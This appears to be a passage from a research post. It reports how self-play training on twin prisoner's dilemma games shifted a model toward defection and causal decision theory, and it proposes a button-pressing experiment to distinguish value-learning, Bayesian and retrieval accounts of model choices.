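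For every prompt, the model gave 16 answers, and each was graded by its average score against the other 15. Training then made answers with above-average grades more likely. If 12 of the 16 cooperate, a cooperator's grade is (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47 and a defector's is 24/15 = 1.6, while the average is 0.75. Training therefore reinforces defection, for the same reason that a value learner moves toward taking two boxes. If the model cooperates with probability p, cooperating scores 2p − 1 on average and defecting scores 2p. Defecting always scores 1 more, but the policy's average score is p, so it falls as the model defects more often.

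After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory when asked directly. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers changed from matching only EDT to matching only CDT, and two changed the other way. The training contained only games, but it also changed the model's answers to abstract questions about decision theory.

A retrieval account can explain this without assuming that Kimi's reasoning about decisions changed. Text that defends defection against a twin usually also defends CDT, so making one more likely could make the other more likely. A commenter on the post, who prefers FDT, suggests such an association. Kimi could already produce arguments for both sides before training. In one sample from the first training step, it produced an argument that defecting is the dominant strategy, then mentioned Newcomb's problem and Douglas Hofstadter's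 idea of superrationality, and eventually cooperated.

The trained model's answers also depended on the question's wording. When asked whether cooperating in the twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, it answered yes in 18 of 20 samples, compared with none before training. But it answered no in all 20 samples when the question was whether LessWrong, a web forum where most users favor one-boxing, recommends irrational behavior in the same dilemma. Naming the forum seems to have brought back the arguments for cooperation.

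The researchers say they designed the training to produce the effect with few resources, and they think it very unlikely that companies train models directly on games like these. More general training with several agents might have a similar but weaker effect. The starting point also differs between models. When asked which decision theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory (FDT) 100 times out of 100.

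### An experiment to separate the accounts

A model that learns values, one that does Bayesian inference and one that retrieves from memory might all take one box in Newcomb's problem, so that problem alone can't distinguish between the accounts. An unfamiliar game in which the three models would choose differently would be a better test.

Suppose players press a blue or a red button. Half are type A and half are type B. Type A players press blue 90% of the time and receive 10 points in 90% of rounds, whichever button they press. For type B players, both figures are 10%. Pressing red always adds 5 points. The prompt contains many rounds by each of a hundred earlier players, with no mention of types, followed by an instruction for the model to make the next press for a new player and earn as many points as possible.

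These numbers match the mixed record above, with blue in place of one box, so blue has averaged 8.2 points and red 6.8. In some versions, the prompt also shows the new player's first three presses but not the points those presses earned.

| New player's earlier presses | Value learner | Bayesian that conditions on its action | Model that copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Blue | Blue | No clear preference |
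| Three blue | Blue | Red | Blue |
| Three red | Blue | Red | Red |

A value learner that keeps one average per button learns nothing from presses without points, so it always chooses blue. A Bayesian treats the presses as evidence about the player's type. Three blue presses favor type A by 9³ = 729 to 1. Pressing red would lower these odds only to 81 to 1, so the forecast is 13.9 points for red and 9.0 for blue. After three red presses, the forecast is 6.0 for red and 1.1 for blue. With no earlier presses, the next press is the only evidence about the type, so the forecast favors blue. A Bayesian that treated its press as an intervention would still choose red, expecting 10 points for red and 5 for blue, so the first row also separates evidential from causal choice.

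A model that copies, as an induction head does, should continue the new player's own sequence. A model that recalls an argument should instead answer according to the story. Researchers could present the same numbers as Newcomb's problem, where current models tend to one-box (blue), and as the smoking problem, where they tend to smoke (red). An FDT agent might also treat these stories differently, because only the predictor's forecast depends on how the agent decides. Researchers should therefore also tell each story in unfamiliar words, keeping its causal structure. If the model's answer changed when only the vocabulary did, that would be evidence for retrieval.

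To check that the model uses the numbers at all, the researchers could raise the bonus for red from 5 to 7. With no earlier presses, red's average would then be 8.8, and both the value learner and the evidential Bayesian should switch to red, while a model that is recalling its answer should give the same one as before.

The Bayesian column applies only if the model compares forecasts. A Bayesian model that only predicted the next press would choose blue after three blue presses, just like a model that copies. Asking the model separately how many points each button would give could help tell the two apart, since a Bayesian model should forecast about 14 for red even while it presses blue. But a model that looks up similar players in the record might give the same forecast. Researchers would therefore also have to disable the model's induction heads and check whether it still makes the same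 forecast.

The value learner in the table is the simplest kind. A value learner that used the player's earlier presses as features could learn to choose red, so a choice of red would be evidence against the simple version but not against every learned optimizer. A model that reasons in writing could carry out any of these calculations explicitly, so the experiment should run both with and without written reasoning. Only answers given without written reasoning bear directly on what a single forward pass computes.
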